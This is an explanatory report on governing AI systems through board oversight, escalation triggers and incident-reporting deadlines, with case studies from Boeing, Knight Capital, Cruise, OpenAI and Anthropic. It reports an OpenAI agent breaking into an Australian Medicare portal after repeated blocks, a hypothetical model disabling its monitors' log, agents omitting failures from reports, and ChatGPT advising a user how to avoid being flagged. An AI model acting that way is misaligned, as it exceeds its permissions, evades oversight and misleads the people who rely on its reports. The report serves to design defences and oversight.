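Directors of many large American companies also have a legal reason to ask for reports, because their companies are incorporated in Delaware. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, the state's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about possible lawbreaking reaches them. *In Re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) quotes a later test, under which directors fail in this duty if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it.

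The ice cream maker Blue Bell is the standard example of having no system. A listeria outbreak in its products killed three people in 2015, and shareholders sued the directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. According to JD Supra's summary, the board had no food safety committee, no regular process for managers to report on food safety and no schedule for discussing it. Blue Bell had nominally complied with federal food safety rules, but the court held that this did not show the board was monitoring safety. A hospital board that relied on the supplier's certificate would be in a similar position.

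Boeing's directors faced both kinds of claim after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no means of overseeing aircraft safety before the first crash in October 2018, and that it ignored warnings between then and the second crash in March 2019. In September 2021 the Court of Chancery let most of the case against the directors proceed, as The D&O Diary (2021) reported. Under the settlement, the company received $237.5 million and had to create a board committee for aerospace safety.

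In January 2023 the court extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company, in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. The court's reasoning starts from directors' dependence on officers for relevant and timely information. Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non Director Corporate Officers* explains that an officer must therefore report upward any credible sign that the company may be breaking the law. If the hospital group were a Delaware company and Palmer knew that the system was unlawfully disadvantaging disabled patients, Palmer would have a personal duty to tell the board. Five weeks after extending the duty, the court dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, according to Goodwin (2023).

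Shareholders rarely win such cases. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes the judge in *Caremark*, who called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Because shareholders are suing on the company's behalf, they must first show that its directors cannot decide impartially whether the company should sue. They usually do this by showing that most of the directors would probably be liable themselves. For that, they need specific facts suggesting bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty; even gross negligence isn't enough.

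Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, who had also decided the 2021 case, dismissed a second suit against Boeing's directors in August 2026. The suit followed a January 2024 accident in which a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off a jet at 15,000 feet. By then the board was discussing safety at every meeting. Its new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Managers had reported on supplier defects, repairs, faulty records and retaliation. Zurn found that none of this had warned the directors of continuing lawbreaking or serious harm to the company in a way that required them to act. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for critical risks, maintain a working escalation process and keep records, made at the time, of how directors responded.

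All this reporting protected the directors, because a board can meet its legal duty by trying to stay informed, even if it doesn't learn what it most needs to know. But the reporting did not prevent the door plug from coming off the aircraft. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets, and nobody replaced the bolts, recorded their removal or inspected the work. Zurn observed that much of what the board had read was unrelated to the cause. A month before the accident, the safety committee had also learned that employees were raising fewer concerns through the company's Speak Up programme than in 2022, which could have meant that there were fewer problems or that employees were less willing to report them.

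None of these decisions concerns AI. EqualAI's advice on overseeing AI also relies on what courts have looked for in other fields, such as a responsible committee, a regular schedule and minutes that record real discussion. Shareholders would find an AI case harder to win because Delaware judges treat lawbreaking, which directors may never knowingly allow, differently from ordinary business risk. Zurn quotes a 2022 decision noting that no Delaware court had imposed liability for failing to monitor business risk alone. EqualAI points out that AI law so far offers few clear standards. A ranking system could therefore serve patients badly without breaking any specific rule. The directors would probably face no liability, so for now protecting patients is a better reason to ask for the report than avoiding lawsuits.

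### OpenAI's board in 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him then left the board.

Helen Toner, one of the three, gave examples on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not know how well those processes worked.

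By then the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the episode for OpenAI, using dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required removal, and that the decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, wrote in *The Economist* that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". They also noted that ChatGPT had used a model already available months before the launch.

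This doesn't answer the question Toner raised. Even if ChatGPT was a modest technical step, the directors may still have had to learn about it from Twitter. The published summary doesn't settle whether Toner's examples are accurate, and people outside the company cannot check them against the full review.

The board had more than one source inside OpenAI, since three of its six members worked there, including Altman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. But the outside directors depended on what those three chose to tell them. In the autumn of 2023 they began to hear a different account from senior executives. Sutskever later testified that he had sent them a 52-page memo about Altman, with much of the material coming from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The board then acted quickly, and WilmerHale noted that it did so without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

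Both the long silence and the hurried ending are easier to understand if the outside directors had no regular way of comparing accounts. If they had met every quarter with the people who ran the safety processes, they could have checked Altman's description while it was still a routine question. They might have found nothing wrong, but they would at least have known whom to ask when the executives came to them.

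### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's current approach leaves less to the chief executive's discretion. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and any internal models that the company decides could pose significant additional risks. It must assess the overall risk and explain why the company went ahead.

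The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if Anthropic justifies its decision partly by marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to the risk already present, including from competitors' models. The trust is an independent body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also require the board's approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability. This requirement seems sensible and fairly easy to add.

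Anthropic shares the unredacted reports with staff who have regular clearance, which may be the most useful part. An engineer who knows that a test went badly can see whether the report mentions it, and staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. By Toner's account, OpenAI's directors had no comparable check on what they heard in 2023.

Anthropic still writes the reports, decides what to redact and judges its own progress. An outside party reviews a report only if it concerns a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Another review covers the company's main procedural commitments every year. Sandlin and colleagues warn boards against "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic has only partly fixed this problem.

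The hospital group can easily copy the practice of sharing reports with staff. If Garrity posts the quarterly report, without patient details, in every staff room, the nurses at Nowak's hospital will see the figure of 2 near misses and know it is wrong.

### When directors have too much to read

Directors are part-time, and the longer a report is, the less likely they are to read its most important page. Shortening a report helps only if it still includes the bad news. In PwC's *Governing what's next* (2026), 82% of directors saw opportunities to improve their board materials. Executives seem less concerned about the materials. In the survey of 524 executives, only 11% thought better or shorter materials would make the board more effective, while about three times as many wanted more openness about risks.

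One remedy is the exception report, which shows only results that have crossed a limit or changed sharply. ("Exception" here doesn't mean a permission, as it does in the draft.) A committee with 30 minutes for AI can spend 75 seconds on each of 24 items, or seven and a half minutes on each of four, which is long enough to ask a second question.

But an exception report covers only the problems that somebody thought to measure. Boeing's missing bolts would not have appeared in one, because nobody had recorded their removal. Managers may also set the limits so that little crosses them. The committee should therefore approve the limits itself and keep the full figures in an appendix. Ames could also choose five overruled rankings at random each quarter and read what the nurses wrote about them.

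Private sessions deal with what people leave out of the papers. The committee could spend the last 15 minutes of every meeting with Garrity, after Palmer and the other executives have left. Ames might ask what Garrity would have written if Palmer were not going to read it. The session should take place even when Garrity has nothing to add. If it happens only on request, Palmer will take a request as a sign that something is wrong, and Garrity may decide that a small doubt isn't worth the trouble.

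Private sessions can also be unfair to Palmer, who isn't there to correct a mistake. Unless Garrity needs confidentiality, Ames should put any serious criticism to Palmer within a few days and before the committee acts on it. OpenAI's board did not give Altman a chance to respond to its criticism before it acted.

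## Setting triggers and deadlines for urgent escalation

The hospital group's quality committee meets four times a year. If the triage system starts giving 5s to people with heart attacks in October, nobody should wait for the December meeting. The group therefore also needs an urgent procedure that works at three in the morning, whoever is on duty.

The procedure has eight steps. Somebody notices a fault, makes the patients safe and logs what happened. Somebody else then triages the concern. The accountable executive hears about it next, then the board, then the supplier and any regulators. Finally, somebody tells the person who raised the concern what the group decided and why.

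### One Saturday night

Suppose Steve Hollis, the engineer, installs an update on a Saturday afternoon. At 22:10 a nurse at Dr Hughes's hospital sees that two patients with oxygen levels below 85% both have a 5. The nurse moves them to a 1 and tells the shift leader, who switches the system off at 22:15. All this happens before any paperwork. Switching the system off must not erase its records, because somebody will need them to find the fault.

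At 22:30 the nurse logs the time, the software version, the two rankings and the patients' condition. It is best to log a concern before anyone sorts it, because a manager who sorts first can decide that a concern isn't worth writing down, and then nobody can check that decision.

The person on call for the patient safety office reads the log, puts the concern at the highest level and phones Ruth Palmer, the chief operating officer, at 22:45. If Palmer hasn't answered by 23:00, the caller tries Palmer's deputy, Ian Dobbs, who has the same authority, even if the caller has left Palmer a voicemail. The call matters because the shift leader can only switch off one hospital's system, while Palmer can find out that the other two hospitals have installed the same update and shut the system down there too until Hollis has undone the update.

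Palmer phones Peter Ames, the committee's chair, by eight the next morning, because Ames may want the committee to meet early and the directors should not learn of the fault from a journalist. Palmer is not asking for permission, since the system is already off.

Hollis phones the supplier the same night. A few days later Fiona Garrity, the head of patient safety, tells the nurse that the update misread one make of oxygen monitor and that the system will stay off until the group has tested a corrected version.

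Some of these steps will overlap when enough staff are available. The order matters most when a shift leader is alone with a full waiting room.

### Severity levels that staff can see

A trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that makes escalation compulsory. It should describe something a tired person can see without knowing the cause. "A patient collapses" is a better trigger than "a serious model failure" because a nurse can see the collapse but not the model failure.

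| Level | Triggers (any one is enough) | What staff do at once | Who hears, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A patient with a 4 or 5 dies or collapses in the department; nurses move two patients in one shift from a 4 or 5 to a 1 or 2 for the same reason; the system does something it has no permission to do, such as altering a record | Switch the system off at that hospital | Palmer and Garrity within an hour; the supplier the same night; Ames by 08:00 |
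| 2 | A nurse moves one patient from a 4 or 5 to a 1 or 2; a patient with a 4 or 5 needs intensive care within 24 hours; the system gives no rankings for 15 minutes | Rank similar patients by hand | The head of department and the patient safety office by the end of the shift; Palmer and the supplier the next day |
| 3 | Any other overruled ranking, workaround or doubt | Write it down | The head of department, in the weekly count |

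A simpler rule, such as "escalate anything serious and use your judgement", can fail even if everyone's judgement is good. Three nurses on different shifts may each correct one absurd ranking and reasonably decide that a single odd result isn't worth a phone call, because none of them knows about the other two. The patient safety office is told about every level 2 event, so it can treat three with the same cause in one week as level 1.

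Judgement also drifts, so a nurse who has corrected ten rankings this month may see the eleventh as normal. The person judging may also have something to lose, as a head of department might just before a budget round. And if the only rule is to escalate anything "serious", nobody can tell afterwards whether a nurse should have phoned, so the group can't correct the rule or defend the nurse.

Anyone should still be able to use their judgement to escalate a concern that meets no trigger, but nobody should be able to hold back a concern that does meet one. If people disagree about whether a trigger has been met, the group should act as if it has until somebody settles the question.

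Triggers can also be too sensitive. The group recorded 41 near misses last quarter, and about a third of its patients arrive at night. If every near miss required a call, Palmer would get about 14 night calls a quarter, or one a week, and might start leaving the phone downstairs. Under the table's rules, most near misses wait until morning, and last quarter's collapse in the waiting room would have been one of very few events that justified waking anyone.

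### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

A trigger is useless if nobody is responsible for responding to it. Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, learned this on 1 August 2012, in a case involving ordinary automated trading software rather than AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, described the case in an October 2013 order.

Knight had installed new code on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. On the day the new code was due to go live, an internal system sent 97 emails about the router to a group of staff between 08:01 and the market open at 09:30. The emails cited the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

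When trading began, the old function failed to detect that orders had already been filled and kept sending them out. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

The SEC regarded the emails as a chance to find the fault before the market opened. The chance may have been slim, because a reader would have had to know what Power Peg was and why anyone should worry that it was disabled. A useful alert would have gone to one named person, required an answer, and been worded something like "server 8 is running different code from the others; do not open for trading".

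Knight also struggled with the next step, making the system safe. It had no procedures for serious incidents, so its technicians tried to diagnose the problem while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there as well. In the hospital group, the equivalent would be a shift leader and an engineer trying out settings while patients wait. The level 1 instruction is therefore to switch the system off, which staff can practise and can do without understanding the fault.

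### Deadlines set by law

The hospital group can choose most of its own deadlines. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, have less freedom. They are subject to California's SB 53 and will be subject to New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice also have deadlines under it.

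Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that SB 53 covers: access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. The fourth kind requires no injury, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", a condition quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

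The table shows what starts each clock. The last column assumes that the clock starts at 18:00 on a Friday.

| Rule | Event | Time allowed | What starts the clock | Latest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk | Saturday, 18:00 |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Third Saturday |
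| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | Monday, 18:00 |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The provider becomes aware that its model was involved | Sunday, 18:00 |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same | Wednesday, 18:00 |
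| EU code | Death | 10 days | The same | Second Monday |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | The same | Third Saturday |

New York's deadline is the hardest to postpone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that either a formal determination or a reasonable belief is enough to start the clock. A developer therefore can't delay the clock by putting off the meeting where it would decide what happened. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also identifies "reasonable belief" as a difference from California's law.

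Companies writing escalation procedures benefit from reading the law itself as well as summaries of it. Goodwin says the 24-hour report goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the 15-day reports. But the text of SB 53 on the legal site Counsel Stack requires the developer to tell an authority suited to the incident, such as a police force or public safety agency. A company that copied Goodwin's summary into its procedure could notify the wrong office in an emergency.

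None of these rules requires a finished investigation. On SB 53's report form, developers give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the company was using the model internally, and they may amend the report later. Under the EU code, companies should provide updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

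The hospital group isn't a frontier developer, and few companies are. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to meet California's definition, though more may meet it now. But hospitals have short deadlines too. EU data protection law, for example, gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach after they become aware of it.

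### A 72-hour timetable

Suppose an engineer at a company that builds AI models notices at 18:00 on a Friday that a model under test has switched off the log its monitors read. This could be a bug, or it could be the kind of deception that both states want reported. The engineer mentions it in a group chat and goes home, and the safety team doesn't triage the message until 09:00 on Monday.

By then 63 hours have passed. If the reporting period began when the engineer noticed, the company has nine hours left to find the engineer, examine the records, take legal advice, brief the accountable executive and write the report. If the incident turns out to involve imminent danger, California's deadline passed 39 hours ago. If the model also disrupted critical infrastructure, the EU code's deadline passed 15 hours ago.

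It is safer to count from the first notice. The company's lawyers might argue, perhaps successfully, that the clock started only on Monday, because one engineer's puzzlement isn't a reasonable belief held by the company. But a company learns through its employees, and a regulator is unlikely to favour a reading that rewards slow triage.

| Hours used | Time | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday, 18:00 | The engineer stops the test, keeps the records and logs the event |
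| 1 | 19:00 | The person on call triages it and phones the accountable executive |
| 3 | 21:00 | The executive decides whether anyone could be in danger and, if so, calls the authorities |
| 4 | 22:00 | The executive phones the chair of the board's risk committee; a lawyer lists the deadlines that may apply |
| 24 | Saturday, 18:00 | The engineer and the lawyer finish a draft that marks what they don't yet know |
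| 44 | Sunday, 14:00 | The executive decides whether to report |
| 46 | Sunday, 16:00 | The company sends the report |
| 72 | Monday, 18:00 | New York's deadline |

This plan leaves 26 hours to spare and also meets the EU code's two-day limit. However, at least four people will have to work through the weekend, some of them on what turns out to be only a bug.

A team that works from 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays is absent for 128 of the 168 hours in a week. If faults arrive evenly through the week, 76% arrive while the team is away and wait an average of 20 hours for it to return. About 10% arrive between Friday evening and Saturday morning and wait more than 48 hours. An on-call rota costs money, but any organisation with a two-day deadline probably needs one.

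### Getting the concern to the supplier

The hospital group can switch its system off but cannot repair it. Other hospitals may be using the same faulty version, and only the supplier knows which ones. Level 1 and level 2 concerns therefore have to reach the supplier as well as Palmer.

The contract should name a person or an on-call desk that answers the phone at night, not just a general support address, and set a deadline for the supplier's reply, perhaps within an hour for level 1. Hollis should send the software version, the time, the inputs without patients' names, the ranking and what the nurse thought it should have been. The contract should also require the supplier to warn its other customers about the fault, and to warn the hospital group when another customer finds one.

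A supplier may have built its product on another company's general-purpose model, in which case the concern also has to reach that model's provider. The EU code's reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, so a delay at the supplier can keep the deadline from starting at all. If the supplier spends three weeks deciding whether to pass on the hospital's complaint, the provider can still report on time. The group should therefore ask which model the product uses and get the right to contact the model's provider directly.

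The EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. Once the high-risk rules apply, an organisation that uses such a system and identifies a serious incident will have to inform the provider immediately, and then the distributor or importer and the authorities. California law also provides for the public to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so a customer there does not have to depend on the supplier.

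### What Cruise left out

Contacting a regulator promptly isn't enough if the message leaves out the worst part. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit the pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, reported in January 2024 that on 3 October more than 100 Cruise employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging. Cruise briefed the city, the federal road safety agency and California's motor vehicle department that day, but its staff did not describe the dragging. They meant to show it by playing a video, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Senior managers were preoccupied with correcting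 press reports that blamed the taxi for the first collision.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, and blamed failings including poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, bad coordination and a hostile attitude to regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. The report omitted the dragging.

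Upward escalation seems to have worked fairly well at Cruise, since the news reached senior leaders within hours. But with so many people informed, each could assume that someone else had told the regulators. A procedure can prevent this by naming one person to tell each outside body. That person should be required to state the worst known fact in words, before showing any video, and then write down who confirmed hearing it. The hospital group's form could begin with the question "What is the worst thing that happened to a patient?"

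### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks by itself, broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research spending on medicines. The agent was an experimental internal model without all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records. The Australian government learned of the breach in September.

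Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show much of what happened in between, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them by date. The times below are Australian. Some American accounts date the breach to 18 June because of the time difference.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal at about 04:00 to 05:00 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
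| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 14 September | Its security staff start to verify the flaw |
| 15 September | They confirm it |
| 19 September | By about this date, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator know |

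OpenAI didn't notice the Australian breach when it happened. After its agents broke into the systems of another technology company, Hugging Face, in July, OpenAI searched billions of earlier test and training runs and found the Australian breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August.

It then took about 30 days to send the email. The security team knew throughout, and the legal team knew by the time the email went out, since both teams prepared it, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. OpenAI has not disclosed when its senior executives or its board found out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and the breach didn't come up. Altman may not have known, which would mean that the warning had gone at least three weeks without reaching him. If he did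 know, he didn't raise it at the meeting, which would be a different and worse failure.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that Kwon also said staff saw the breach as "a technical situation" and so looked for technical people to tell. This shows how escalation can fail when it depends only on staff judgement, since security engineers who find a flaw in somebody's website normally write to the address for reporting flaws. A trigger such as "one of our agents has entered a government system without permission" would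 have sent the matter to an executive, however the engineers had classified it.

Waiting for the facts didn't make the message accurate. The email told Services Australia that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But OpenAI's later statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among what the model retrieved. An early notice that said "we don't yet know whether it took credentials" would have been more useful than a late one that wrongly ruled that out.

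The Australian side was also slow. Its staff first saw the email at 14:12 on a Friday and began verifying the flaw on Monday, much like the safety team in the timetable above. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reported that the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, conceded that the agency could manage the inbox better. Organisations that publish an address for warnings need escalation triggers for the messages they receive there, and one trigger should be a report from an AI company that its model has been inside the organisation's server.

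The deadlines in California's SB 53 would probably not have helped. Nobody was hurt and no model weights were stolen, so the breach doesn't clearly fit any of the law's four categories. The EU code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches comes closer, but the website was in Australia and the model was not on the market. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome it. Until such a law exists, companies have to write this trigger themselves. OpenAI now has an alarm that goes off if a model misuses the internet during testing, and Kwon said this had let the company tell New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours.

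### When the first report comes from a model

When an AI agent does the work, it may be the only one to encounter a fault, and its report on the task may be the first anyone reads. That report may leave out an obstacle that blocked part of the work, such as a missing file.

An omission like this can be harder to spot than an error, because the report reads as though the work went well. Suppose Kavita Rao, the group's analyst, has an agent compile the monthly count of missed emergencies, and the agent can't open the file from Dr Hughes's hospital. If it counts only the other two hospitals and doesn't mention the missing file, the group's rate will appear to fall, because Hughes's hospital has the highest rate of the three.

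Rao could tell the agent to begin every report with what it could not open, finish or verify, and to write "nothing" if there were no such problems. But the agent may not follow that instruction every time, so Rao also needs a check that doesn't rely on the agent's report. The hospitals' records show that 2,833 patients were given a 4 or 5 that month. If ordinary software counts the records the agent opened and finds only 2,500, Rao knows that the agent didn't open 333 of them, even if it didn't report this. The group can make any such mismatch a level 2 trigger.

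The same applies when an agent is blocked. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent in the Medicare case was blocked repeatedly before it found a way around. Software can record each block and alert a person after, say, the third, without waiting for the agent to report it. Someone with the authority to stop the agent has to be on call to receive that alert.

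## Deciding what to do when a concern is disputed

A concern can reach the right people on time and still lead to no action because they disagree about it. The hospital group's last quarterly report listed one such dispute. Dr Hughes and Fiona Garrity want nurses to rank patients over 80 without the triage system, while Ruth Palmer wants to wait for more data.

Both sides have a case. Suppose that last quarter's 8,500 patients ranked 4 or 5 included 850 people over 80, who accounted for 4 of the 14 missed emergencies. The rate would be 4.7 missed emergencies per 1,000 patients over 80 and 1.3 per 1,000 among everyone else. If age made no difference, four or more of the 14 patients would be over 80 only about 4% of the time. But very old patients need intensive care more often whoever ranks them, so Palmer can fairly ask whether nurses would do any better.

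### Who decides, and what happens in the meantime

Under the group's map, Hughes, Garrity and Palmer can stop the whole system, but none of them clearly has the right to stop its use for just one group of patients. The simplest fix is a rule that anyone who may stop the system may also stop part of it.

With that rule, Garrity could have told nurses in September to rank the over-80s themselves, and Palmer could have asked the committee to reverse the decision. Without it, specialists like Garrity can only recommend, and an executive can block a recommendation by delaying. The rule prevents this because a specialist's decision stands until somebody overrules it.

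The default should therefore favour whichever mistake does less harm. Suppose 3,000 patients over 80 arrive each quarter and a nurse needs two extra minutes to rank each one without the system. The group would waste 100 hours of nursing time a quarter if Hughes is wrong, but waiting a quarter could mean about three more missed emergencies if Palmer is wrong. In this case, the specialists should be able to act first.

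Specialists who don't bear the consequences of a stoppage may suspend systems too often. To guard against this, the group could make Garrity's suspensions lapse after 14 days unless the committee confirms them, and count how many turned out to be unnecessary. Acting before a dispute is settled is also harder to justify when the action can't be undone. A hospital can switch a system back on, but a company can't undo giving a user's name to the police.

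Whoever overrules a specialist should write down the reason and the evidence that would change the decision, and sign this record before the decision takes effect. This takes perhaps 15 minutes. Without a signed record, a company may struggle to show later why it made the decision. Lawyers may object because a court can order the company to hand the record over, but the dispute will still appear in chat messages and be remembered by the people who were overruled.

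An appeal should go to somebody who neither made the decision nor works for the person who did. In the hospital group, appeals against Palmer's decisions should go to the committee, and appeals against the committee's decisions to the full board. One appeal, within a week, is enough for most disputes. Staff who can't safely appeal in their own name need a protected channel.

Finally, a refusal should expire on a set date, since a head of department who has lost an argument once may hesitate to raise it again. The group should reopen the question sooner if it learns new facts or changes the rule it based the refusal on.

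### The account that OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home. The attacker then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before dying by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI confirmed the outline in a letter that its vice-president of global policy sent to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The user then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but found this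 account only after the attacker's name became public.

The Wall Street Journal revealed the disagreement among staff. It reported that about a dozen employees discussed the account, that some of them urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, and that management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Later accounts differ on the number of dissenters. The mother of one injured child said that 12 employees had wanted to contact the authorities (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California*, 2026). The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account recommended doing so, according to McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026). The Journal's report fits the lower number better, because it said that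 only some of the dozen urged managers to contact the police.

Only part of what the reviewers read is public. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026), which draws on material from the chat history, reports that the user later described the banned conversations to ChatGPT on the second account. The user said that the conversations had named a real shopping mall as the target and the user as the attacker, but that the scenario was not real. ChatGPT then suggested ways for the user to avoid being flagged again. If the user's description was accurate, the reviewers had a target and a perpetrator, and had to judge whether the user meant it.

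### What the lawsuits allege and OpenAI denies

Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in April 2026. According to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*, the families allege that the safety team urged leaders to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about a user. They allege that leaders refused because one warning would set a precedent, OpenAI would then have to report every such user, and the public would learn how many there were.

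Thirty more complaints followed on 2 September and named an executive. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports the claim that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. The global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, allegedly overruled them. According to one complaint, Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and Altman ratified it. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand.

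Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations factors played no part. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't name who made the decision.

A signed record of the decision, if OpenAI has one, could settle much of this dispute by showing who decided, whether anyone overruled the investigators, and why. OpenAI now has to defend the decision in 41 lawsuits, and a document from June 2025 would be stronger evidence than Kwon's word. It might also help the plaintiffs, which is the usual argument against keeping such a record.

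The cases are still at an early stage. OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. In November it also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn the police. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. According to McIntyre, OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. On 17 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley will hear the request to move the cases to Canada, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

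On 3 December Corley refused to keep the chat logs secret. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found no specific, compelling reason to seal them, though she allowed narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons. The court is due to release them on 8 December, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. The logs will help readers judge whether the account met OpenAI's threshold, but are unlikely to show who at OpenAI made that judgement.

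### The privacy case for a high threshold

A high threshold is easier to condemn after a massacre than it was in June 2025, when OpenAI's reviewers could see only what the user had written so far. Many people write about violence they never commit. Some are writing fiction, and others are using ChatGPT as they might use a therapist. If they expect a police visit, they may stop talking to anyone.

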